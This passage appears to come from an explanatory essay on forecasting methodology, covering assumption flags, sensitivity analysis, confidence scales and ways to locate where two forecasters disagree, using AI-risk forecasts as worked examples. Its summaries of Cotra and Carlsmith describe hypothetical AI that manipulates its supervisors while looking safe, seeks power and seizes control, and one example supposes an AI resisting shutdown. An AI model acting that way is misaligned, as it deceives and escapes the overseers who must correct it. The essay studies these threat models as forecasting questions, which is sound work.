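Support for a link can come from measurement, such as METR's data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, or from established theory. For example, if a tenth of a research project cannot go any faster, the whole project cannot go more than ten times faster, however much AI speeds up the rest. Analogy is weaker support, as when someone predicts the spread of AI from the spread of personal computers. A forecaster relies on intuition when they find a link believable but can't say why.

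A good measurement can still be poor support for a link. Someone who extends METR's trend line to 2029 has data for the past but is assuming the trend will continue. The flag should therefore describe the support for the link itself, including the step from what researchers measured to what the scenario requires.

A probability already expresses uncertainty, so the range around it needs a definition. One workable definition is the span in which the forecaster expects their own probability to fall after studying the question seriously, without waiting to see what happens. The range for a fair coin has no width, because further study wouldn't change the probability of 0.5. For the claim that automated research would greatly speed up AI progress, a probability of 0.5 might have a range of 0.2 to 0.8.

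Under this definition, some flags are also inconsistent. A forecaster's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after further study, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who now says 0.97 can therefore allow at most a 6% chance that further study would lower their probability to 0.5 or below. A paper from the US National Intelligence University, NIU (2024), makes a similar point with an invented forecast, calling it nonsensical to say that one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow and then to express low confidence in that judgment.

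### Why weak support and heavy dependence differ

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) recommends asking how valid each assumption is and, separately, what the impact would be if it were invalid. Its example from 1940 shows why the second question matters. The British and French commanders expected Germany to attack through Belgium and Holland, as it had in the First World War. The assumption seemed fair, and they deployed their forces accordingly. But the main attack came through the Ardennes and cut off the forces they had sent forward.

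An assumption can also be doubtful without mattering much. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report on AI risk, claims that making AI systems safe will itself require hard, novel science. It also states that its overall argument does not rely on this claim, so the argument could survive if the claim were wrong.

Sensitivity analysis measures this dependence by changing one input, holding the others fixed and recording how far the result moves. In a chain of three links, P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃, so changing p₃ by an amount Δ changes the result by p₁ × p₂ × Δ. This equals (P/p₃) × Δ, so a change of a given size has the largest effect in the link with the lowest probability. The effect also depends on how far each link could plausibly move. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the path has a 16% chance, using invented ranges.

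| Link | Probability | Plausible range | Chance of the whole path across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company automates its AI research | 0.8 | 0.7–0.9 | 14–18% |
| Progress then speeds up greatly | 0.5 | 0.2–0.8 | 6–26% |
| AI then overtakes human experts in every field | 0.4 | 0.05–0.6 | 2–24% |

Even an excellent study of the first link would probably change the answer by only two percentage points, while studying either of the others could change it by ten or more.

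The answer changes again when the forecaster includes the other paths to the same outcome, which raised the total to 21%. If the speed-up became impossible, the path in the table would drop to zero but the total only to 9%, because AI could still overtake the experts more slowly. A forecaster who cares about the final outcome should therefore test the total rather than a single path.

Changing one input at a time can also hide the worst errors. Suppose the second and third links both depend on whether AI companies have enough computing power for experiments. A forecaster who is wrong about that will be wrong about both links. With both probabilities at the bottom of their ranges, the path has a 0.8% chance, and with both at the top it has a 38% chance. Analysts often use a computer to draw thousands of combinations from the ranges, with related inputs moving together, and look at the spread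 of the results, but neither this nor changing one input at a time accounts for a link that nobody wrote down.

### How other fields label their assumptions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. According to *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors first grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They then use some judgment to combine the two grades into a level of confidence, from very low to very high, which is not a probability. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities, and authors should use it for a single event only when their confidence is high or very high.

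The guidance forbids authors from using "about as likely as not", a probability of around 0.5, to express a lack of knowledge. If the processes behind a quantity are poorly known, authors should not assign a confidence level, but should grade the evidence and agreement and explain the factors involved. A scenario forecaster can't quite do the same, because multiplying the probabilities along a scenario requires a number for every link. The nearest substitute is a number with a wide range and a prominent flag.

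Two more of the IPCC's rules apply to scenarios. When one finding is conditional on another, authors rate the cause and the effect separately, so they can be sure of what a collapsing ice sheet would do while doubting that it will collapse. They also rate their confidence in any assumption to which a result is particularly sensitive. The IPCC's agreement grade is less suited to scenario forecasts. If two forecasters give a link 0.4 and 0.1, a label that includes agreement would make the link look weak just because they disagree about it, so they should grade only the evidence.

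*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires US intelligence analysts to separate the information they hold from their assumptions and judgments. They must state an assumption openly when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important information gap, and they should explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they also name indicators that would change the judgment. ODNI approved a further revision in June 2023, according to the intelligence community's page *IC Analytic Standards*.

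The directive has its own likelihood scale, and the words do not mean what they mean to the IPCC.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence (ICD 203) |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

An intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Forecasters from different fields should therefore give each other probabilities as numbers.

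To find assumptions, analysts use a key assumptions check. They write down the conclusion and list every premise behind it, including unstated ones. For each premise, they ask why it must be true and whether it could have been true in the past but less so now. Then they keep the premises that must be true for the conclusion to hold. The *Red Teaming Handbook* suggests looking for phrases such as "typically", "experience has shown" and "would have to be", which often signal a hidden assumption, as in "After a serious accident, governments would have to act". In one version, which IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* takes from a textbook by Beebe and Pherson, the group then sorts the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

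In assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues developed at RAND, planners first identify "load-bearing" assumptions, whose failure would force them to rethink the plan completely. A blog summary, *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026), gives the example of a project timeline that depends entirely on one employee. Planners then ask which of these assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that events within the life of the plan could plausibly break them. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose signposts, which are early signs that it is failing, and prepare actions to protect it or cope without it. Forecasters can use signposts in the same way. If a chain of reasoning depends on AI companies having enough computing power, falling spending on data centres would be a signpost.

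Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much of the research on AI risk, asks for what it calls reasoning transparency. *Reasoning Transparency* (Muehlhauser 2017) advises writers to show which considerations matter most to their conclusions, how confident they are in each major claim and what support they think they have. Its unusually detailed list of kinds of support separates careful study from shallow skimming, and expert opinion the writer can assess from expert opinion the writer can't. It also includes vague impressions, general intuitions and sources the writer no longer remembers.

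Muehlhauser's examples show that a good flag can be blunt. One passage estimates the cost of several medical trials, then says the numbers are "just pulled from vague memories of conversations" and could be wrong by a factor of ten. Another, from Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI, puts the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness", so readers can tell that the writers would give up the 10% figure before the 1% figure. But there are limits to how much documentation Muehlhauser recommends. A review of one malaria charity by the evaluator GiveWell has 125 endnotes, which Muehlhauser thinks is probably more than most analysts should attempt.

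### Whether readers understand the labels

Intelligence agencies have had discouraging results with confidence labels. The 2007 version of the analytic standards told agencies to state their confidence but did not define the term. According to NIU, most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed on the criteria for each. All of them emphasised the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Reports that put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence confused senior officials, and the 2015 directive banned the practice. NIU's researchers reported in 2019 that the confusion had continued and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Their evidence is a review of guidance, internal discussions and readers' complaints, so it shows that people had trouble but not how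 many.

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the experts who write the IPCC's reports, who should understand the labels best. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than experts from other disciplines. When the experts judged confidence, they gave more weight to evidence than to agreement. Although the guidance treats confidence and likelihood as separate scales, the experts gave wider probability intervals for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence".

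Readers ought to widen a range when the evidence is weaker, but each reader widens it by a different, unstated amount. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers may interpret likelihood words differently when the possible consequences seem large, as they usually do in forecasts about AI. A forecaster can avoid much of this ambiguity by writing "0.4, range 0.05 to 0.6" instead of "moderate confidence".

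It is less clear whether flagging assumptions improves anyone's judgment. In the RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that no agency they asked routinely measured the effect of structured techniques. The few experiments they found tested related methods and gave mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two trials. A method for comparing rival hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without a background in intelligence. Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred. In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, though their logic was not always transparent. The main reason to flag assumptions in forecasts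 is therefore that it makes disagreements easier to understand, since the evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate is weak.

### Flags in arguments about AI

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in 2022, argues that AI systems would more likely than not take over from humanity if three named assumptions all held:

- **Racing forward:** AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before the models could defeat humanity.
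- **HFDT scales far:** "human feedback on diverse tasks", which means training one model on many kinds of work and rewarding results that people rate highly, eventually produces AI that can advance science by itself.
- **Naive safety effort:** companies work on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

Of her three assumptions, Cotra considers the second plausible enough to examine, though she does not defend it in the essay. She says she adopts the other two as a starting point for discussion, not because she believes them. She wants to find out what would happen without special precautions so that people can discuss which precautions would help.

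Her conclusion is therefore a conditional probability of over 50%, and quoting it as her overall forecast of a takeover omits the three assumptions it depends on. If a reader gave those assumptions a 20% chance of all being true, and takeover a 60% chance if they were, this path would contribute 12 percentage points to the reader's total probability of takeover.

The label "adopted for discussion" gives the reason an assumption is in the argument, but not how likely it is. Elsewhere in the essay, Cotra expects that if enormously powerful AI is possible, someone will try to race ahead and others will feel pressure to keep up. She also notes that if companies do race, the assumption about naive safety may turn out to be effectively accurate. So the assumptions about racing and naive safety may both be fairly likely, and they would tend to hold or fail together. A reader who took "for discussion"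 to mean "improbable" would misunderstand her view.

She also separates her premises from her inferences. The premises are that a company trains a model in this way and that the model becomes a competent, creative planner. From these she infers that the model would understand its own training, learn to look safe while manipulating its supervisors, and eventually try to seize control. Some machine learning researchers told her they thought her simplified scenario was more likely than she did, but that the overall risk of dangerous models was much lower. They must therefore disagree with her mainly about the inferences, and more evidence that the training method works would not settle that disagreement.

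*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* has a similar structure. Its authors invite readers who reject an early section to read each later one as claiming only that its conclusion probably follows if its assumptions hold. They say they are fairly confident of most individual claims, but think some sections probably contain mistakes, which could plausibly change the conclusions dramatically. These views are consistent because small doubts about many claims add up.

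Scott Alexander flags some of his forecasts in Astral Codex Ten as much more speculative than others. He bases his date for AI that can do most knowledge work largely on measured trends. He expects the step from there to AI smarter than the top human geniuses to take one to ten years (the 25% and 75% points), partly because chess and Go programs needed only a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everyone. He puts the point after which humans could no longer stop a hostile AI at 3 to 50 years after AI can do most knowledge work, and calls this range a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others".

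The speed of recursive self-improvement is a gap in Alexander's model, and a sensitivity check makes it look more serious. Fast self-improvement is Alexander's main reason for thinking that three milestones could come early: AI that can do most knowledge work, AI beyond human genius, and AI that compresses a century of technology into a year. If the guess about speed is wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

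Alexander also flags deference, and mostly follows the AI Futures Project's current timelines. Within that group, Alexander sides with Eli Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because Kokotajlo's view seems to need a long argument about computing power that Alexander can't fully follow. Knowing this is useful to anyone combining forecasts, because counting Alexander and the AI Futures Project as two independent opinions would count much of the same evidence twice.

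### Comparing two people's flags

None of these schemes comes with instructions for comparing the flags of two people who disagree. The rule proposed below combines parts of them and has no track record.

If forecaster A's chain is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16% and forecaster B's is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4%, they agree on the first two links. The whole fourfold gap comes from the third, the chance that AI overtakes human experts in every field once progress has sped up. Their next step should depend on whether each has flagged that link as supported or as a guess.

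| Flags on the third link | Kind of disagreement | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "guess", and each range contains the other's number | Over guesses | Look for a way to measure the quantity |
| Both say "supported" | Substantive | Compare the evidence and how each side reads it |
| One says "supported", the other "guess" | Over the status of the evidence | Examine whether that evidence bears on the link |

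Suppose both call the link a guess, and A gives it a range of 0.05 to 0.6 while B gives it 0.03 to 0.5. With the other links fixed, A's range for the whole path is 2% to 24% and B's is roughly 1% to 20%. Each person's range includes the other's answer, so neither has much reason to defend their own figure. If they need a joint decision before anyone can measure the quantity, they could use the midpoint of their two estimates, 0.25, which gives 10% for the whole path, and check whether the decision would change at 4% or 16%.

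Now suppose A and B both call the link supported. A cites chess and Go, where AI passed the best humans soon after reaching professional level. B replies that AI learns much of what it knows from human work, and that there is less of that work to learn from at the top of the human range. They could first agree on which fields count, then look at those where AI has recently reached expert level and see how long it took to go further.

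In the mixed case, A cites the same games, but B has no rival evidence and doubts that games reveal anything about medicine or law. B might accept a figure near A's if the comparison held. They should therefore argue about the comparison before the exact probability.

Flags can also reveal a problem where the numbers agree. A and B both gave 0.5 for the second link. If both marked it as a guess, their agreement is no evidence that 0.5 is right, and a new finding could move their estimates in opposite directions.

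The table leaves out some awkward cases. Two people may both write "guess" but give ranges of 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.05 to 0.2, so that each rules out the other's number. The ranges are probably more informative than the word, and each person should explain why they rule out the other's number. If only one range excludes the other person's number, the person with the narrower range is claiming to know more and should explain first.

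A forecaster can flag a link honestly and still be wrong. The commanders of 1940 could have marked their assumption as supported and cited the previous war. Forecasters can also choose flags strategically. Calling a link a guess, with a range wide enough to contain anything, protects them from criticism and can hide a real dispute. Calling it supported shifts the work of refuting it to the other side. Asking for the evidence behind each flag makes it harder to pass off a guess as supported. Asking what observation would narrow the range helps expose feigned uncertainty, since someone who sincerely has no idea should welcome that observation.

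Overconfidence is harder to catch because the forecaster doesn't notice it. In their IPCC guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. Forecasters should do the same with their flags, particularly if they work together. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from incomplete understanding or rival ways of framing a problem, so even ranges that people write alone are likely to be too narrow.

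A flag may also list evidence that the forecaster found only after forming the belief. Muehlhauser acknowledges having held the four main assumptions of a report on consciousness before starting the research, and becoming more convinced of them along the way, perhaps because the arguments were good and perhaps because of confirmation bias. The flag "supported" would be accurate in either case, but if the belief came first, refuting the listed evidence might not change it.

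Forecasters can test their flags without waiting for the scenario to play out. They could record probabilities and flags for many links, then record the probabilities again a year later. The probabilities of links marked as guesses should on average have changed more than those of links marked as supported, provided that comparable amounts of new evidence arrived for both. If both groups changed by about the same amount, readers learned very little from the flags.

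## Finding the link on which two forecasters part

Two forecasters who have each written out a chain may differ a little on every link, and it is often hard to tell which difference matters. The simplest way to find out is to talk. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes a structured conversation that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches to people who disagree.

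### Double crux

Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim that they also disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. The person who believes the original claim would drop it if they learned the second was false, and the person who rejects it would accept it if they learned the second was true. In Sabien's example, the original claim is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and the second might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes.

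The two forecasters first define their terms and choose a specific case to argue about. Each lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists. Once they have a candidate, they imagine learning the answer to check that it would change their minds. If they can't test the candidate directly, they look for a further claim that would settle it, and repeat this until they reach one they can research.

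Sabien counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone knows whether it is true, because both people agree on what the original claim depends on. Two forecasters might agree, for example, that an intelligence explosion depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. They would still disagree about whether one will happen, but they would know what to investigate.

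Few forecasts depend on a single claim in this way. Sabien acknowledges that someone may have about eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough, and advises people in that position to say so and move on. The definition is also too strict for probabilities, because an answer that moved a forecaster from 90% to 60% would matter a lot even though the forecaster would still think the event likely. Sabien's evidence for the method is CFAR's experience of using and teaching it, and Sabien's later handbook version is labelled "preliminary/tentative". Forecasters who have put numbers on their links can also calculate how much each link contributes to the gap between their forecasts.

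### Dividing the gap between the links

Let forecasters A and B fill in the same chain, A with the probabilities a₁ to aₙ and B with b₁ to bₙ. Their final answers, P_A and P_B, are the products of these numbers. The ratio of the answers is therefore the product of the ratios at each link, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

ln(P_A/P_B) = ln(a₁/b₁) + ln(a₂/b₂) + … + ln(aₙ/bₙ).

Dividing each term by the total gives that link's share of the gap. The shares are exact and add up to 100%.

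Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI suits this calculation because Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises and multiplied them. This gave about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later, according to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked reviewers for their own probabilities, which Carlsmith published with *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The six probabilities from reviewer Eli Lifland, now of the AI Futures Project, multiply to 30%.

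| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Log of the ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070, people can build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 90% | 0.118 | 7% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 75% | 0.629 | 36% |
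| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 90% | 0.325 | 18% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 80% | 0.693 | 39% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **30.0%** | **1.765** | **100%** |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment make up three quarters of the gap between Carlsmith and Lifland. Debating when such AI will arrive would not narrow it, because they already agree on that premise.

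Lifland's written comments give a possible reason for the gap on the later premises. Lifland thinks the argument leads readers to ask whether some particular AI systems would disempower humanity, when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that could. That state is harder to reach when many groups can build such a system. Carlsmith agreed that such a state is important, but thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other issues.

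The calculation uses ratios because differences in percentage points can be misleading. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith reports the median answers of a group of superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records. They gave 5% for disempowerment, 35 points below Carlsmith, and 40% for catastrophe, 55 points below. The difference in points is larger for catastrophe, but Carlsmith's number is eight times theirs for disempowerment and only 2.4 times theirs for catastrophe, so disempowerment contributes 65% of the gap and catastrophe 27%.

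The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them 80%, 90% and 58%. Those premises have negative shares of the overall gap, meaning that agreeing on any one of them would make the gap larger. Their shares add up to −22%, and those of the last three premises add up to 122%. Carlsmith considers the catastrophe premise largely a matter of ethics, so more evidence about AI might do little to settle that part of the disagreement.

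This calculation works better for individuals than for groups. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer for the whole argument was 1%. The shares above therefore describe a composite forecaster whose views may not match anyone's in the group.

The reviewers David Wallace, a philosopher, and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%. For timelines, Wallace gave 10% and the engineer 90%; for high-impact failures, Wallace gave 95% and the engineer 10%. If such AI became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's other numbers would imply a risk of 17% and the engineer's a risk of 2.5%. Wallace gave no number for the last premise, which this calculation treats as certain. When two overall answers are this close, each link's percentage share of the gap becomes enormous and hard to interpret, but the logs for each link still show where the two people differ.

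The link a forecaster is least sure of can be a minor source of disagreement. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares condenses the argument into three premises and gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of Soares's hope comes from the chance that the first premise is false because there is more time than expected. But Carlsmith gave that premise 65%, and this difference explains only about a tenth of the gap between Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Nearly all the rest comes from disagreement about what happens once the technology exists.

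Sometimes disagreements over individual links don't account for the whole gap between two forecasts. In his review, Daniel Kokotajlo gave six probabilities that multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The difference may come from routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out, or from doubts about the multiplication itself, since he also raised the multiple-stage fallacy. When comparing Kokotajlo's 65% with Lifland's 30%, it helps to list that difference separately, because it makes up over half of the gap on a log scale.

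### When the model is not a product

Many models add several routes together, as in the earlier table of ways AI might overtake human experts. Taking logs doesn't split a sum neatly into separate terms, but two forecasters can swap parameters instead. They start with A's numbers, replace one with B's, and record how much the answer changes. They then do the same with each remaining number until all of them are B's.

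In a simple version of the earlier example, let q be the chance that companies automate AI research in time. Let r be the chance that AI then overtakes human experts, and s the chance that it does so without automated research. The total is

P = q × r + (1 − q) × s.

A gives q = 0.8, r = 0.25 and s = 0.05, for a total of 21%. B agrees about s but gives q = 0.2 and r = 0.10, for a total of 6%. The table shows how they would divide the 15-point gap.

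| Order of swaps | Answer after one swap | Points due to q | Points due to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, then r | 9% | 12 | 3 |
| r, then q | 9% | 3 | 12 |

The number they swap first appears to account for most of the gap, because what happens after automation matters a great deal if automation is likely and much less if it isn't. Log shares don't have this problem in a pure product, because each swap multiplies the answer by the same factor in any order.

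One solution is to average over every possible order, which gives 7.5 points each. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It treats the two numbers fairly but hides their interaction, so the forecasters should probably also report the range of 3 to 12 points. The range shows that B could bring A's forecast down from 21% to 9% by winning either argument, and that winning the other would lower it by only 3 more points.

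Carlsmith tried an informal version of this with Soares. He asked how Soares's pessimism would change if AI improved more slowly, if it were harder for one system to overpower the rest of the world, or if more time passed between human-level AI and AI that could design deadly nanotechnology. When he asked about human-level AI arriving after 2070, Soares replied that the odds would be much better. Soares's 95% figures therefore depend partly on human-level AI arriving early, and someone who expects it later can't simply copy them into their own chain.

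### What one person would learn from an answer

Comparing numbers shows where two people differ now. They may also want to know which future event, or which piece of research, would be worth waiting for. The value of information (VOI) of a crux measures this for one person. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50% and falls to zero when p is 0% or 100%. For an ultimate question U and a crux C,

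VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))].

The first term is the person's uncertainty now, and the part in square brackets is the uncertainty they expect to have once they know the answer to C. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the difference between the two as the expected improvement in the forecaster's log score, which measures accuracy by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. This difference also equals the mutual information between the two questions, as *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) notes.

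The next table works this out for two invented forecasters.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the crux | 70% | 20% |
| Probability of U if the crux happens | 30% | 10% |
| Probability of U if it doesn't | 5% | 0.5% |
| Probability of U now | 22.5% | 2.4% |
| Entropy now | 0.769 bits | 0.163 bits |
| Expected entropy after the answer | 0.703 bits | 0.130 bits |
| **VOI** | **0.066 bits** | **0.033 bits** |

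The answer's VOI in bits is twice as high for A as for B, but it would remove 9% of A's uncertainty and 20% of B's, because B is already nearly certain. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also report each VOI as a percentage of the maximum, which is what the person would gain from learning the answer to U itself.

VOI depends on both how far an answer would move a forecaster and how likely the forecaster thinks that answer is. An event they consider almost impossible has a low VOI, even if it would completely change their mind. This makes VOI useful for deciding what to watch, but a poor guide to what would be most persuasive if it happened.

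The formula assumes that the forecaster is coherent, meaning that P(U) equals the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of each answer. People are often incoherent in this sense. Hickman and Agrawal, in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, give the example of an expert who first puts U at 10%, then thinks about a related event and gives numbers that imply 13%. They leave such inconsistencies in their calculations because a question that changes someone's mind is informative. Their formula measures how far each conditional probability lies from the original P(U), which gives the same result as the entropy formula when the forecaster is coherent. When the forecaster is incoherent, their formula can make an irrelevant event look informative. If the expert gave 13% whether or not the event happened, it would still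 give a positive VOI, although the expert learned only from thinking harder. The entropy formula would give a negative VOI, because 13% is less certain than 10%.

### What an answer would do to the gap

The crux in the table would also affect the disagreement between A and B, which is now 20.1 percentage points. If the crux happens, they will be at 30% and 10%, a gap of 20 points. If it doesn't, they will be at 5% and 0.5%, a gap of 4.5 points. The average of their probabilities for the crux is 45%, so the expected gap is

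0.45 × 20 + 0.55 × 4.5 = 11.5 points.

A and B would calculate different expected gaps because they assign the crux different probabilities. A expects the gap to fall to 15.35 points, and B expects it to fall to 7.6. Coherent forecasters can't expect their own probability to change on average, so each expects the whole narrowing to come from the other. A expects to stay at 22.5% on average while B rises to about 7%, and B expects to stay at 2.4% while A falls to 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people have an opportunity to bet when they expect to learn much more or much less than their opponents expect them to.

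If B also gives the crux 70% and the other numbers stay the same, B's probability for U becomes 7.15%, so the gap starts at 15.35 points. After the answer, the expected gap is still 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 15.35 points. The crux is informative to both of them, but resolving it isn't expected to bring them closer.

This is true in general. If two coherent forecasters give a crux the same probability c, and their probabilities for U differ by d₁ if the crux happens and by d₀ if it doesn't, then their difference now is

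d = c × d₁ + (1 − c) × d₀.

The expected size of the gap after the answer is c × |d₁| + (1 − c) × |d₀|. The size of a sum is never greater than the sum of the sizes, so the expected size can't be smaller than |d|. It equals |d| if the same forecaster has the higher number in both cases, and is larger if the answer would change which forecaster has the higher number.

For instance, suppose A and B both give a 50% chance that governments pass a strict AI law. A sees the law as a sign that AI has become alarming, and gives U a 40% chance if it passes and 20% if it doesn't. B sees the law as protection, and gives U a 10% chance if it passes and 30% if it doesn't. Their current forecasts for U are 30% and 20%, a gap of 10 points, but the expected gap after the vote is 20 points.

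The expected gap can therefore shrink only if the two people disagree about how likely the crux is. Sabien's definition of a double crux requires this disagreement. In the 20.1-point example, A and B differ by 50 points on the crux. The crux would raise A's probability for U by 25 points and B's by 9.5, an average of 17.25. Multiplying that average by the 0.5 difference on the crux gives 8.6 points, which is exactly how much the expected gap falls. The other 11.5 points come from their disagreement about U when they suppose the same answer to the crux. With a perfect double crux, this remainder would be zero, because they would agree about U whichever answer they both supposed.

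Rosenberg and colleagues measure the change in the gap with the value of discrimination (VOD), which uses logarithms instead of percentage points. They combine what Alice would gain in log score by adopting Bob's view if Bob is right with what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's if Alice is right. Adding the two gives a disagreement of

D(p, q) = (p − q) × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))],

where p and q are their probabilities for U and the logarithms are to base 10. VOD is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement after the answer. A positive VOD means that the two people expect to converge, and a negative one that they expect to move apart. To weight the two answers, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of each person's odds for the crux. In the 20.1-point example this gives 43% instead of 45%, and the disagreement falls from 0.22 to 0.08.

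In the original example, Alice gives AGI a 99% chance and Bob gives it 1%. Alice puts the chance of AI doom at 60% whether or not AGI arrives, while Bob puts it at 60% if AGI arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't. Their disagreement about doom is now 1.28. It would vanish if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. With the two answers weighted equally, the VOD is about 0.52. The question's VOI for Alice is zero because neither answer would change her estimate of doom, but the answer could still reduce their disagreement by changing Bob's.

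Like the gap in percentage points, VOD can't be positive when both people give the crux the same probability. Two people who disagree about the distant future would need to find a near-term event that they disagree about sharply and that matters to at least one of their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people who are far apart rarely have such a question, because if it existed they would already disagree less. In their study, one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Many smaller cruxes together might close more, but their VODs can't simply be added, because the answers may overlap.

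### When people think in different concepts

These calculations all assume that both people mean the same thing by each link. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail even for a carefully worded question. When two forecasters are asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, the worried one may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while the sceptic may picture a harmless incident that technically counts. They will then give very different probabilities of catastrophe, although they might agree completely about any particular incident.

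Forecasters may also reason with different basic concepts, which Hickman and Agrawal call "primitives". In their example, Arjun thinks in terms of institutional competence, while Bernice thinks separately about how effective a government would be in each of two crises. Bernice needs answers to questions about both crises, but Arjun finds the two questions almost redundant because he thinks a government that handles one crisis well will very likely handle the other well.

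Suppose Arjun and Bernice both give a 50% chance that the government handles the first crisis well. If it does, Arjun gives a 90% chance that it also handles the second well, while Bernice gives 50%. They disagree about whether a single cause lies behind both outcomes, but they could still give the same overall probability that the second crisis is handled well. On a shared chain, this could look like an ordinary disagreement about one link, because the log calculation would put the whole gap on the second crisis. A study of how well government performance in one crisis predicts performance in another would help them more than a study of the second crisis alone.

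Soares and Carlsmith ran into a similar difficulty. Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with advanced capability, planning and an understanding of power. Soares prefers to think about systems that can reason long and deeply enough to invent things like dangerous nanotechnology, and he says this difference may explain some of their apparent disagreement. Soares counts any AI that can design a working nanomachine as a planner, because the AI has to focus on what the machine will do in the real world. Carlsmith wonders whether a system could do such work through narrow, rigid routines, as squirrels store nuts for winter without planning for winter in general. The two might therefore answer a question about "planning" AI differently even if they expect the same machines.

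Hickman and Agrawal suggest that people forecast on each other's trees, the diagrams in which each person breaks the ultimate question into smaller ones. Arjun puts his probabilities on Bernice's tree, Bernice puts hers on Arjun's, and they discuss the results. They can then ask whether they disagree about the probabilities, how much each question matters, or how the questions are related.

The pattern of answers gives some clues. The table shows two invented outcomes of such an exchange.

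| Whose numbers, on whose tree | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arjun's numbers, Arjun's tree | 21% | 21% |
| Arjun's numbers, Bernice's tree | 20% | 8% |
| Bernice's numbers, Arjun's tree | 7% | 19% |
| Bernice's numbers, Bernice's tree | 6% | 6% |

In outcome 1, each person gets almost the same answer on either tree, so they disagree about the probabilities. In outcome 2, the answer depends on the tree and hardly on who fills it in. One tree may leave out a route to the outcome or lead people to ignore a connection. Arjun should also worry that his own beliefs produce both 21% and 8%, and should work out why before defending either number.

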